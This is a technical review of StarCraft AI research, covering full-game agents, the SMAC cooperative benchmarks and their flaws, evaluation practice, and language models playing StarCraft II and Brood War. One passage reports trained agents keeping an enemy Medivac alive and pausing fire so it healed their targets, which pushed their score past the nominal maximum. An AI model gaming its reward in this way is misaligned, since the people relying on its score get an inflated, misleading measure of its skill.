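| AlphaStar, final | All races, four maps | Camera; 200–259 APM on average | 384 TPUs, 44 days | Battle.net players | 61–29 |
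| TStarBot-X | Zerg mirror, Kairos Junction | No camera; 232 APM | 144 GPUs, 57 days | Two Masters, two Grandmasters | 35–1 |
| SCC | Terran mirror, Triton | Raw interface; about 400 APM | About 1,000 games at once per agent, 58 days | Four ranked players; two professionals | 17–3; 4–0 |
| DI-star | Zerg mirror | – | Five weeks | Top professionals | "Multiple games" |
| ROA-Star | Protoss mirror, Kairos Junction | Unit list and overview map; under 240 APM | 256 GPUs, 50 days | Four professionals; amateurs | 35–30; 20–0 |

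TStarBot-X has a far better record than ROA-Star, but it mostly faced weaker players using an unfamiliar race, and none of them played more than 13 games. ROA-Star faced professionals who had time to adapt. Three of them played long series, and ROA-Star would have beaten all three if each series had been a best-of-three. Either agent might be better, and a direct match could not show which, because one plays Zerg and the other Protoss.

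Elo ratings cannot be compared across these projects, because each project chose its own zero point and opponents. TStarBot-X's ratings start from the elite built-in AI, SCC's start from its own imitation network, and AlphaStar Unplugged gives the "very hard" AI 1,000 points. AlphaStar's rating of 2,968 is also imprecise, because an agent that wins every test game has no finite Elo rating, and the rating of one that wins nearly every game depends on a few results.

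The built-in AI is a common opponent, but it is too weak to distinguish between good agents. "Elite" and "very hard" appear to be two names for the same AI, which the SCC and AlphaStar Unplugged papers both describe as the strongest that does not cheat. One set of AlphaStar's imitation networks beat it in 94% of games but was rated more than 1,400 points below the final agent. TStarBot-X's imitation network beat it in 90% of games but still lost games to Platinum players.

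TStarBot-X and DI-star would be easier to compare, because both projects have released Zerg agents that could play each other under the same conditions. Those matches would still not show how the agents rank against human players. TStarBot-X, SCC and ROA-Star did not repeat AlphaStar's ladder test because their developers had no access to Battle.net. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still treats AlphaStar as the milestone for StarCraft II.

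## Cooperative unit control: SMAC and its successors

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC as a common test for cooperative reinforcement learning. SMAC consists of small battles with no bases, resources or scouting. AlphaStar commands a whole army, but each SMAC agent controls a single unit and has to learn to fight alongside the others against an enemy controlled by the game. A training run takes 8 to 16 hours on one graphics card, so many more groups can train agents on SMAC than on the full game.

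### How a battle works

The 2019 paper lists 14 scenarios. In some, both sides have the same units, such as two Stalkers and three Zealots each. In others the enemy has more, as when five Marines face six. A few require a specific tactic. Three Stalkers can beat five Zealots only by kiting, which means retreating from these short-range fighters and shooting them as they chase. In "corridor", six Zealots have to block a narrow passage so that 24 Zerglings cannot surround them.

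Each agent in SMAC sees the position, health and type of units within a distance of nine, and can attack enemies within a distance of six. It can't send messages, and it can't tell a teammate that is out of sight from a dead one. At each step it moves in one of four directions, attacks a chosen enemy or stops. Units in StarCraft II normally return fire automatically, but SMAC turns this off for the learning side, so the agents have to learn to do it.

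All agents receive the same reward, made up of points for damage, 10 more for each kill and 200 for winning, scaled so that a complete victory is normally worth 20. Sharing the reward makes it hard to work out which agents earned it. For example, a Marine that runs away receives as much as the four others that win the battle.

SMAC allows centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm may use every agent's observations and the full state of the map. During execution, each agent must act only on its own observations and actions so far. AlphaStar's value function also received hidden information during training, but its policy could combine everything its units saw. SMAC's agents cannot combine their observations in this way during execution, and Samvelyan and colleagues say this restriction makes the benchmark unsuitable for training agents to play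 the full game.

### Dividing up the team's value

Several SMAC algorithms train each agent i to estimate a value Qᵢ for each of its possible actions, and then combine these into a team value, Q_tot. The simplest, value-decomposition networks (VDN), adds them up. QMIX, the best performer in 2019, combines them with a network that sees the full state, under the condition

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

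Raising one agent's value therefore never lowers the team's. If each agent picks its own highest-valued action, the team gets the combination with the highest Q_tot, and no agent needs to know what the others are doing.

The condition also limits what QMIX can represent. Suppose two Marines face two enemies. The team's value is 8 if both shoot the first enemy, 6 if both shoot the second and 3 if they split their fire. Each Marine's better target depends on the other's choice, but the condition requires each Marine to rank its targets the same way whatever the other does at that moment. QMIX can therefore only approximate these values, though it may still find the best pair of actions. Marines can also coordinate through a shared habit, such as shooting the weakest enemy in sight.

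In the first experiments, QMIX won more than 95% of games on the five easiest scenarios. It was also the only method to make real progress on any of the five hardest, doing so on two. Independent Q-learning, which treats teammates as part of the environment, struggled on most of the easy scenarios. A script that made the whole team attack the nearest enemy did poorly overall, which Samvelyan and colleagues took as evidence that SMAC required more complex behaviour.

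### An enemy with one order

The SMAC paper describes the enemy as the built-in AI at its "very difficult" level. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, doubted this because the enemy units behaved so simply. They ran three scenarios with agents that acted at random, changing the difficulty level but keeping the random seed fixed. The rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. They then removed the AI player, and the enemy units behaved exactly as before.

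The enemy's only instruction, set by a script in the map file, is to advance towards a point near the agents' starting position and attack whatever it meets. Its units choose targets by the game's standard rules. Winning a SMAC battle is therefore much weaker evidence of skill than the label "very difficult" suggests. Samvelyan and colleagues wrote that the difficulty setting does affect how the enemy controls its units, though they may have left out a "not".

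Michalski and colleagues then rebuilt SMAC as SMAClite, a simpler program that does not need StarCraft II. It differs from the original in small ways, such as lacking attack animations. When they moved trained agents from SMAClite to SMAC without further training, the average reward fell from 20 to 9.0 in a battle between Stalkers and Zealots, and from 24.6 to 6.7 in a battle with Medivacs, aircraft that heal other units. The researchers emphasise that the agents still did better than at the start of training, which suggests that the two programs require similar skills. But the size of the drop suggests that much of what the agents learned depended on details of the simulation.

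The figure of 24.6 is above the nominal maximum of 20 because the agents exploited enemy healing. They left the enemy Medivac alive until last, and sometimes stopped shooting so that it could heal their targets and give them more damage to deal. The original SMAC has the opposite flaw, since its agents lose reward whenever an enemy heals. Neither reward matches winning exactly, so researchers usually report win rates.

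### Policies that could not see the battle

In most SMAC scenarios, the same units start in the same places and the enemy follows the same order. To test whether agents needed to observe the battle at all, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (*SMACv2*, 2022) trained policies that received only the time step and the agent's own identity. Such a policy can learn that unit 3 should move north at step 5 and attack at step 12, but it gets no direct information about any unit's position or remaining health.

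They first used MAPPO, a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used general-purpose method. They then tried QMIX only on scenarios that MAPPO had not completely solved this way. The paper's learning curves fall into four groups.

| Win rate without observations | Battles |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable from normal MAPPO | 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots each; 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots each; the same with a Colossus each; 20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings each |
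| Clearly lower than normal, but still high | 8 Marines against 9; 27 Marines against 30 |
| Good with QMIX | 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings, where MAPPO learned nothing; a mixed Terran team of 10 against 12 |
| No good policy found | 5 Marines against 6; 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots; 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6; corridor |

In the first group at least, a team can win by replaying a nearly fixed sequence of actions. The Baneling battle may need even less. Michalski and colleagues took an agent from the very start of its SMAClite training and tested it on that battle in the original game, where it earned 19.0 of the 20 reward points.

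These policies still received some information about the enemies, however, because SMAC gives each agent a list of the actions it can currently take, and an attack appears on the list only if its target is alive and in range. Ellis and colleagues left this list in place, so a policy that learned to attack enemy 3 if possible and otherwise enemy 2 would still respond to where the enemies were. The result therefore shows that the agents needed little information, but doesn't show that they could do without it entirely.

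A second test measured how well a network could predict QMIX's team values when some or all of the observations were hidden. With all observations hidden, the average error was below 12% of the mean value in every scenario except five Marines against six. This evidence is weaker, because if a skilled team reacts constantly and its battles therefore always go to plan, the values will also be easy to predict from the time alone.

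Ellis and colleagues also argue that limited sight matters little in SMAC. Hidden information makes a task truly cooperative only if one agent sees something that another needs and cannot work out alone. SMAC's units start close together and can see farther than they can shoot, so they mostly see the same things.

### What SMACv2 changed

SMACv2 makes three changes:

- **Random teams.** Each unit's type is drawn at random from three types belonging to its race. The enemy gets the same team, plus randomly drawn extra units in the uneven scenarios.
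- **Random positions.** The two armies either start as mirror images on opposite sides, or the agents start in the middle with enemies along the four diagonals.
- **Different ranges.** Units use their real sight and attack ranges from StarCraft II, with a minimum attack range of two.

There are 15 scenarios, five for each race: 5 against 5, 10 against 10, 20 against 20, 10 against 11 and 20 against 23. After 10 million training steps, the policy without observations had failed on all of them. The ordinary algorithms won roughly half their battles against armies of equal size, but very few when outnumbered, particularly at 20 against 23. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, but MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training stopped.

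The test battles come from the same probability distribution as the training battles, so they are new to the agents only in a limited sense. A team of five units drawn from three types has only 21 possible compositions, and the agents will probably have met nearly all of them in training. With teams this small, most of the novelty comes from the starting positions.

An optional version limits what agents can see. The first agent to spot an enemy sees it normally, but a single random draw decides whether each of the others can see that enemy for the rest of the battle, with probability p that it can. This version also removes the list of available actions, because the list would reveal which enemies were in range. With six agents against five enemies, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some battles at p = 1 but struggled at p = 0, the recommended setting, and had similar results at p = 0.5.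 The test is demanding but artificial, since a unit may be unable to see an enemy standing beside it.

None of these changes affects how the enemy fights. An agent that does well on SMACv2 can handle many starting positions but may still depend on an opponent that simply advances and attacks.

### Enemies that vary or learn

Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *SMAC-Hard* that agents trained against a single script learn its weaknesses instead of sound tactics. Their benchmark lets researchers edit the enemy's script, choose among several scripts at random for each game, or have a second learning team control the enemy. In its black-box test, agents face edited scripts they did not see in training. Deng and colleagues report that leading algorithms struggled against edited and mixed opponents, and that agents had difficulty applying what they had learned to unfamiliar scripts.

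This is the cooperative equivalent of the held-out opponents used to test AlphaStar's league. It has the same limitation, because a set of scripts covers only the tactics its writers thought of. *SLICR* (2026) extends SMAC-HARD by training enemy teams and freezing them as a population of opponents, much as AlphaStar's league did. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the battle fixed and changes several features of the enemy's behaviour at once, so researchers can separate the effect of a new opponent from that of a new scenario.

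*StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the scripted opponent with learning algorithms in a benchmark called SC2BA. In its paired mode, two algorithms train against each other. In its mixed mode, one algorithm trains against nine opponents that do not learn: eight already trained teams and the usual built-in opponent. Li and colleagues tested eight algorithms in both modes.

No algorithm was best in every paired battle. DOP, which trains policies directly, led in four of the seven even battles for most of training, and QMIX led in two. Most of the methods that train policies directly did worse as training went on. Their opponents were also improving, so their own play may not have deteriorated. When algorithms play only one another, their average win rate cannot rise above about 50%, however good they all become.

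In another test, each algorithm controlled five Marines against six controlled by COMA, the weakest algorithm in the even battles. Nearly all of them failed, including DOP. Li and colleagues conclude that current algorithms are extremely sensitive to small differences in numbers, but a simpler explanation is that one extra Marine is a large advantage. In Lanchester's square law, a rough model of ranged battles, an army's strength grows with the square of its size. The strengths of five and six Marines are therefore 25 and 36, and if both sides are equally skilled, the larger one wins with about three Marines left. Agents can win this battle in the original SMAC because the scripted opponent makes poor use of its advantage, which COMA could learn to use.

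Both modes produced stronger agents than the script did, which is the more useful finding for training. When Li and colleagues matched agents trained in SC2BA against agents trained only on the script, the SC2BA agents won more often, with those from the paired mode slightly ahead. The paired mode's lead over the mixed mode may come partly from extra practice, because its standard setting is 10 million steps and the mixed mode's is 2 million. The study leaves open what happens when several opponents learn at the same time, and it doesn't include MAPPO, one of the strongest methods on SMAC.

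### Battles that need a plan

*HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the task itself, with 12 maps based on the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of military ruses. The maps are about six times the area of SMAC's, units have more abilities, and the agents can often win without killing every enemy. On one map, the agents' seven Zealots are too far from their base to save it from a large enemy force that is attacking it. If the Zealots approach the enemy's base instead, the attackers turn back to defend it. The attackers' fast vehicles arrive before their infantry, so the Zealots can fight the two groups separately.

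Hong and colleagues tested 21 learning algorithms, and nearly 80% of the algorithm-map pairs ended with a win rate of zero. All 21 scored zero on three maps. The best, dTAPE, won more than 80% of games on five maps, including 97% on the one just described. The curves stop at 2 million training steps, a fifth of the number used for SMACv2, so some of the zeros may reflect short training.

They also ran 432 trials with four language models, which won three. The instructions included the intended solution in 144 of the trials, but the models won only one of these, so being given the plan was clearly not enough. GPT-5, for example, had to lower a barrier to let enemies in and then raise it behind them, but it often raised it immediately after lowering it. The software that translated between text and game commands may have caused some failures. The models also date from 2025, so newer ones may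 do better.

A high win rate did not mean that an agent had used the stratagem. An algorithm called RIIT won 93% of games on one map in its first run, but replays showed that it had found another way to win. Hong and colleagues therefore propose further measures, including damage to key targets, the share of units that survive and how often agents use special abilities. Another measure is how far a unit travels towards its target:

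(v · t) / |t|²,

where v is the unit's movement from start to finish and t is the straight line from its starting point to the target. A unit that ends at the target scores 1, and one that ends where it began scores 0.

The agents differed most clearly from people in how often they used abilities. On the barrier map, a human expert used abilities twice per game, compared with 18 to 78 times for the language models and up to 600 times for the learning algorithms. The evidence for the other measures is weaker. Hong and colleagues report strong correlations with win rate (R² of at least 0.6) in 12 of 30 cases, but four of those 12 rest on three data points each. With three points, two unrelated quantities would reach that level about 44% of the time. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that none of the measures can establish whether an agent intended to deceive its opponent.

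In *Two-Bridge*, Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) test a simpler kind of choice. Five Marines start on a map divided by a cliff, with two bridges across it. They can win by reaching a beacon or by killing a group of enemy Marines. The nine versions of the task vary the number of enemies (three, five or eight) and whether the beacon or the enemies are closer.

QMIX, MAPPO and a version of PPO that controlled all five Marines together each trained for 10 million steps. Their win rates generally stayed below 60% unless the beacon was closer, and most failures came from running out of time. The agents rarely won by fighting, even against three enemies. The penalty was 15 points for timing out and only 10 for losing the battle, so they had no incentive to stall. The timeouts more likely happened because the agents had not learned to move reliably towards either goal.

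Panda and colleagues interpret the results as indecision between the two goals, but the interface may be partly responsible. The agents received a coarse map and each unit's health, but not the exact positions that SMAC provides. The beacon also earns 25 points and winning the fight only 10, so an agent may prefer the beacon because of the reward, not because it is the easier goal. The enemies stand still until provoked and nothing on the map is hidden, so the task does not test scouting or adapting to an opponent.

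### Tuning, seeds and the choice of maps

Scores from these benchmarks also depend on how researchers run and report experiments. Samvelyan and colleagues recommended five training runs with different random seeds and 32 test games at each checkpoint, and reported the median. In 32 games, an agent that wins half the time has a standard error of about nine percentage points. In their summary, they still count an algorithm as the best on a map if its median is ahead by 1/32, or one game.

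*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multiagent learning. A third of them gave no measure of uncertainty. The results reported for QMIX on the same SMAC map also varied widely between papers. Different game versions and training times explained some of the variation, but results still differed between papers that matched on both.

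The choice of maps can change which algorithm performs best. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC data and confirmed that QMIX beat VDN across all 14 maps. When they kept only six maps, a typical number for a published paper, the difference disappeared, and VDN even appeared to learn faster. There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, so researchers who choose after seeing the results have many chances to find a set that favours their own method.

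HLSMAC shows why one run is not enough to judge an algorithm. On one map, the Qatten algorithm's win rate averaged 29% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 41 points, which is consistent with two runs that won no games and one that won about 87%. Hong and colleagues ran only nine of the 21 algorithms three times, so a 0% win rate for one of the other 12 may just be bad luck.

Careful tuning has also removed much of the apparent advantage of specialised methods. Ellis and colleagues cite studies in which tuned versions of QMIX and MAPPO won nearly every game on most SMAC scenarios. Independent PPO, which lacks the central information MAPPO uses in training, also performed strongly. In Ellis and colleagues' own SMACv2 experiments, the two PPO methods performed almost identically, and QPLEX, a later alternative to QMIX, did worse than QMIX on several maps. Central information may therefore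 matter less in these battles than the designers of specialised methods assumed. However, independent PPO usually trains one network on all the agents' experience, so the agents do not learn in isolation.

Some of the improvement came from changing what the agents could see. The main MAPPO study altered SMAC's observations and state, although under SMAC's rules researchers should leave both unchanged. Ellis and colleagues did not use those changes. dTAPE's lead over QMIX on HLSMAC suggests that specialised methods may still help on harder tasks, but that comparison used one run for QMIX and three for dTAPE.

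### How much room is left in 2026

The original SMAC has been close to saturation for years. Gorsane and colleagues found that by 2021 the best published win rate was at or near 100% on most of the 14 most popular maps, and between 80% and 90% on the rest. These results come from different papers, so a single algorithm may not have achieved all of them. But they leave little room for new methods to show improvement, and in 2026 Panda and colleagues still describe SMAC as nearly saturated.

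It is harder to tell how close SMACv2 is to saturation, because no well-known survey has tracked its best scores in the same way. The 2022 results left much room for improvement, especially in the outnumbered battles, and in 2024 Deng and colleagues wrote that many algorithms still had trouble learning it reliably. The highest possible score is also unknown. Some random combinations of teams and positions may be impossible to win, so SMACv2 could be saturated well below 100%.

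Researchers have added tests with varied opponents. *MARPO* (2025) uses SMAC-HARD alongside the original SMAC. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its method against a mixture of enemy scripts on three familiar SMAC battles, including five Marines against six.

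## Language models playing StarCraft

AlphaStar and the agents that followed it learned to play from StarCraft games. A large language model learns mostly from text, so researchers have to convert the game into text for the model and convert its answers into game commands. The code that does this can also handle much of the play, such as placing buildings and choosing targets, so a win rate measures the model and the code together. Most tests of language models use StarCraft II's built-in AI as the opponent. Two tests from 2026 use Brood War, and in one the model writes a program that plays in its place.

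### Turning the game into text

*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2024) describes an environment called TextStarCraft II. A program summarises the game as a list of counts covering resources, units, buildings, work in progress, research and visible enemies. The language model reads the summary, assesses the situation and picks actions from a fixed list, such as training a Zealot, building a Gateway, sending a scout or attacking the enemy base. The program searches the model's answer for phrases that match the list and queues those actions. Scripts decide where each building goes and which enemies the units shoot, and the model never gives an order to an individual unit.

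Language models are also slow for a real-time game. GPT-4 needed 2.3 seconds per step, during which StarCraft II advances about 52 times. A small model with 1.8 billion parameters needed only 0.064 seconds. To reduce how often it queries the model, the program collects several observations, sends one combined summary and asks for several actions at once. Ma and colleagues call this the chain of summarization. But the later actions in the queue are based on older information.

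Some tests avoid the problem of slow responses by pausing the game until the model answers. A model that plays well under that rule may still lose in real time, so a win rate is hard to interpret unless the researchers say whether the game was paused.

### One opponent with two names

The built-in AI has ten levels, and papers do not name them consistently. The game's menu and Blizzard's API use the same names for levels 1 to 3 (Very Easy, Easy and Medium) but different names for levels 4 to 10.

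| Level | Name in the game's menu | Name in the programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Hard | MediumHard |
| 5 | Harder | Hard |
| 6 | Very Hard | Harder |
| 7 | Elite | VeryHard |
| 8 | Cheater 1 (Vision) | CheatVision |
| 9 | Cheater 2 (Resources) | CheatMoney |
| 10 | Cheater 3 (Insane) | CheatInsane |

Elite is the strongest level of the built-in AI that does not cheat, and some earlier papers call it "very hard". The level names below are from the game's menu.

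Beating Elite is a real test for a language model, but AlphaStar passed it at an early stage, when its imitation networks won 96% of Protoss mirror games against Elite. The comparison is rough because AlphaStar's networks controlled their own units and most of the language models played against Zerg.

### How little it takes to beat Harder

In the main TextStarCraft II experiment, each model played 20 games as Protoss against a Zerg AI at level 5 (Harder). GPT-4 Turbo won 12 games, GPT-3.5 won 11, Gemini Pro 5, GLM-4 4 and Claude 2.1 3. Only the two OpenAI models won more than half their games, though Ma and colleagues write that most of the models they tested defeated this AI. Llama 2 70B, which had no extra training for the task, could not produce usable commands.

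The researchers also trained small models on records of GPT-3.5's games. One with 1.8 billion parameters won eight of 20 games, while GPT-3.5 won 11, a difference that could easily be chance. The small models showed much less strategic variety than GPT-3.5 and mostly built large numbers of Stalkers. If a small model that repeats one simple plan does nearly as well as the model it copied, winning at this level is weak evidence of strategic reasoning.

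Models trained only on wins did clearly better than those trained on all the recorded games, winning 48 of 100 games compared with 28. Models trained only on the wins in which the player made the best use of its supply, the limit on how many units it can have, won 54, which is too close to 48 to establish a further gain.

The same 1.8-billion-parameter model played ten real-time games against each of four people. It lost every game to a professional rated 5,918 MMR and to a Grandmaster rated 5,001, split its games with a Gold player rated 2,556, and won every game against a beginner. Ma and colleagues conclude that it was on a par with Gold players, but it played only one, and the scripts controlled its units during the fights.

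### What the prompt changed

The best evidence that the model itself mattered comes from a comparison of two prompts given to GPT-3.5. The simpler one asked for an overview of the game, both sides' strategies and the most important information. The longer one also asked about units, economy and technology, requested suggestions in each area and told the model to choose specific actions. The longer prompt raised the win rate from 12.5% to 84% at the Hard difficulty level and from 0% to 50% at Harder. At Very Hard, GPT-3.5 won only 8.33% of games even with the longer prompt, which is what one win in 12 games would give.

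If the scripts were the same in both conditions, they cannot explain this difference. But the experiment does not show how good the model's decisions were. A stronger test would keep the scripts and replace the model with a fixed build order and attack time. If this fixed plan also won half its games against Harder, the model's analysis would have added little.

One published example shows how poor that analysis could be. About 15 minutes into a game, the model had roughly 3,000 minerals and 4,900 vespene gas unspent, yet it described its economy as stable, with a good balance of the two resources. A competent player would see a serious problem, since unspent resources do nothing to win the game.

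Ma and colleagues nevertheless argue that their agent makes more rational decisions than AlphaStar. In one game it saw a Roach Warren, which lets a Zerg player make an early attacking unit called the Roach, and proposed building defences. They contrast this with a game in which AlphaStar failed to prepare for an air raid. The written explanation makes the language model's choice easier to follow, but these are selected moments from games against very different opponents, since AlphaStar was playing a Master player and the language model was playing a built-in AI.

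### Giving the model control of individual units

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the scripts that control units in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*. In SC2Arena, the model receives an entry for each fighting unit, giving its identification number, position, health and current activity. It must answer in JSON, a text format for structured data, naming the units, the command and the target. To keep the list readable, the program combines routine workers into one entry and places each unit next to its nearest neighbour.

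LLM-PySC2, a language-model environment from 2024, also allows low-level commands. Shen and colleagues say it does not support all three races or matches between agents, and that earlier work with low-level commands focused mainly on small battles. They also say TextStarCraft II lacks matches between agents, although its developers describe a mode for them.

StarEvolve, the agent built for SC2Arena, has a planner that proposes commands in ordinary English, such as "Build a Barracks", and an executor that turns each one into JSON. Verifiers check both stages and send mistakes back for correction. One verifier is a language model that checks the plan against a list of rules.

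Shen and colleagues tested what these parts contributed by having the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, play 60 mirror games against Elite in each of four arrangements.

| | With planner | Without planner |
|---|---|---|
| With verifiers | 55% | 40% |
| Without verifiers | 37% | 2% |

The 2% is one win in 60 games. With the full setup, nearly half of the model's decisions were valid commands, compared with about a fifth when it had neither planner nor verifiers. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from issuing more valid commands, which good play requires, rather than from better strategy.

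Changing the model had a smaller effect than changing the setup around it. At Very Hard difficulty, with the planner and verifiers in place, Qwen3-8B won 45% of games, Qwen2.5-7B 55% and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 73%. The largest gap between models was 28 percentage points, compared with a 53-point change from altering the setup around one model.

The rules also supply knowledge of StarCraft. Some only prevent errors, such as spending more than the player has, but others give strategic advice, such as when to build another Gateway or when an army has too many Zealots and needs Stalkers. A published prompt includes a warning that the enemy will attack fiercely at three minutes and an instruction to start producing an army by 2:30. Code adds some of these rules to the prompt only in certain situations, such as when supply is low. SC2Arena removed the scripts that move units, but its agent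 still depends on advice that people wrote.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on selected games raised its win rate at Very Hard difficulty to 72%, about the same as DeepSeek-V3's. Shen and colleagues call this self-improvement, but they also describe the training data as distilled from strong models such as DeepSeek. At least part of the gain may therefore come from imitating stronger models.

The example game in the paper takes place on a map of only 48 by 48 squares, with the two main bases 23 squares apart. An army can cross that distance very quickly, which favours early attacks and reduces the need for scouting or a long-term economy. If the experiments used this map, their win rates would be weak evidence of performance on a normal tournament map.

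The difference in level names also affects the paper's comparison with TextStarCraft II. Shen and colleagues list win rates of 70% for StarEvolve without fine-tuning and 50% for the older system, both under "Harder", but the first figure appears to be for level 6 and the second for level 5. At level 6, StarEvolve won 70% of its games, or 85% after fine-tuning, and the older system won 8%. StarEvolve's lead is therefore larger than the paper's comparison shows, though the maps may have differed.

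### Build orders learned from professionals

Another approach is to train small models on expert games and have a general language model choose between their suggestions. Ahn, Kim and Choi (2025) do this in *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* with a system called HIMA. They grouped replays of professional games by the kinds of units each player built and trained three specialist models for each race. For example, one Protoss specialist might prefer aircraft and another ground units.

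Each specialist proposes a sequence of actions for the next three minutes and explains its purpose. GPT-4o-mini resolves conflicts between the proposals and combines them into one plan. If more than ten enemy units come into view, it discards the plan and asks the specialists for new proposals. Planning three minutes at a time requires far fewer calls to a language model than asking what to do every few seconds. It also makes invalid orders less common, because the specialists have learned sequences in which each building comes after the ones it requires.

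Ahn and colleagues extended TextStarCraft II to all nine combinations of races and played 50 games at each difficulty level. Their system, HIMA, did best as Protoss against Zerg, winning 92% of games against Harder, 84% against Very Hard, 82% against Elite, 68% against level 8, which can see the whole map, and 16% against level 10. The best earlier system in their comparison, HEP, had won 25% against Elite.

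The other races did much worse. Against Elite, Zerg won between 0% and 14% of games, depending on the opponent's race, and Terran won between 0% and 10%. Playing Zerg against Terran, HIMA won 84% of games at Harder but only 12% at Very Hard.

Ahn and colleagues attribute the Terran results to that race's need for more precise unit control, which their system does not focus on. If they are right, the system succeeds with Protoss partly because Protoss units fight well enough under simple control. The amount of training data may also matter, since the Terran specialists had about 31,000 examples and the Protoss specialists about 40,000, but the Zerg specialists had as many as the Protoss ones and still did poorly. The 82% result against Elite comes from one match-up, so it does not show how well the system plays StarCraft II in general.

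### A fast model with a slower planner

By September 2026, researchers could use much stronger general models. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a fast model that chooses from a list of options. GPT-6 reviews the game about once a minute and after important events, and sets goals such as the number of bases, what to save for and when to attack. JEV then chooses individual actions while the game keeps running, with a median response time of 0.42 seconds. Code places the buildings and carries out the army's orders. Neither model had any extra training on StarCraft.

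The combined system played as Protoss against Zerg. It beat Harder once, Very Hard once and Elite twice, then lost its only game against level 8. The four wins cost an average of $3.71 each in model fees, of which GPT-6 accounted for $3.56. The two wins against Elite show that the system can beat it, but give little idea of how often. An agent that wins 22% of its games against Elite would win two out of two about 5% of the time.

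JEV also played one game alone, against Easy, and reached the 20-minute limit without winning or building a second base. This happened because the code showed JEV only the actions it could afford at that moment. A new base is expensive, so if JEV kept buying cheaper things, the option to expand might never appear. In the combined system, GPT-6 can reserve money for a base, and the code then hides less important purchases until there is enough.

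The researchers state that this comparison does not isolate the planner's apparently large effect. They also improved other parts of the system at the same time, including the descriptions of the available actions. The combined system never built a Sentry, a Protoss support unit, because the code never offered it as an option. In one win against Elite, the system built High Templar but never researched Psionic Storm, their main attack, so it evidently could win without using all its technology well.

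The same study tested unit control in 35 small battles from SMAC-HARD, with three attempts at each. The models chose a move for every unit, and the game waited for their answers. JEV alone won three of 105 attempts and killed 17% of enemies on average, while the combined system won seven and killed 38%. Language models did similarly badly in the HLSMAC trials. JEV-Star's victories in full games therefore do not show that its models can control an army in detail.

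All four systems have played Protoss against Zerg, which allows a rough comparison.

| System | Language models | Control of units | Harder | Very Hard | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextStarCraft II | GPT-3.5 | Scripts | 50% | 8% | – |
| StarEvolve | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Model, with rules and checks | – | 85% | 95% |
| HIMA | Three specialists and GPT-4o-mini | Scripts | 92% | 84% | 82% |
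| JEV-Star | GPT-6 Astra and JEV | Scripts | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

StarEvolve's higher win rate against the stronger opponent is probably due to chance, since each rate comes from 20 games. The ranking of the systems is also unreliable, because they differed in maps, game versions and the help they gave their models. StarEvolve used a far smaller model than JEV-Star, so the table cannot show whether larger models play better or worse.

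### Playing Brood War directly

The built-in AI follows a script, so a language model may beat it by finding one plan that works. Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* instead had language models play one another through coding agents, which are programs that let a model run commands and divide its work among copies of itself. The leading entries played 18 games each and there were 171 matches in total, which is consistent with 19 entries each playing every other entry once. Some entries used the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

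OpenAI's Astra won all 18 games at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, 16 at medium and 14 at low. Anthropic's Claude Fable won 15. These results only compare the entries with each other, and a weak player can win every game if its opponents are weak enough. Swerdlow judged that none of the models played above beginner level, and he thought a beginner who built Photon Cannons beside the enemy base would have won every game. He does not report a systematic test of this, but the recorded games contain many basic mistakes.

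Acting quickly enough was one of the main difficulties. Older models often played as if the opponent would wait while they reasoned. One Grok 4.6 entry issued only six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never built a fighting unit. The winning Astra entry averaged 12.6 actions per minute. With reasoning set to low, it acted twice as fast but won fewer games.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, did best at the medium setting, with 13 wins compared with 12 at low and 11 at xhigh. These differences are too small to establish that more thinking hurt it.

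Some tactics succeeded because the opponents were slow. OpenAI's models often sent a worker across the map to attack enemy workers or buildings, and the opposing model sometimes took dozens of seconds to respond. A person would usually deal with a single worker immediately, so this tactic may have little value against faster opponents.

The models also failed to coordinate copies of themselves. OpenAI's entries often assigned the economy, unit production and the army to separate copies, but these communicated little. The copy controlling the army sent each new unit into battle alone while the others were trying to assemble a large force. When Swerdlow helped direct the model, it planned its attacks much better and its copies worked together. This suggests that some of the weakness lay in organising the work over time, though he does not give a win rate for the assisted games.

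### One hour to write a bot

*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++. The model starts with a bot that only gathers minerals, the code of three demonstration bots, and two standard libraries for analysing maps and simulating fights. It can compile its bot, run practice games and read reports on them. When the hour ends, the finished bot plays at computer speed without further help from the model, so the model's response time does not affect the match.

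The test measures programming and experimentation as well as knowledge of StarCraft. The strongest bots in the final tests are human-written programs, so they are much more demanding than the beginner-level play in Brood War Bench.

Version 0.1 came out on 26 September 2026, and *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) reported the second version on 15 October. In it, nine models wrote five bots each, and each bot played 18 games against each of 13 opponents (ten human-written bots and the three demonstration bots). GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were effectively tied for third, with average win rates between 37% and 39%.

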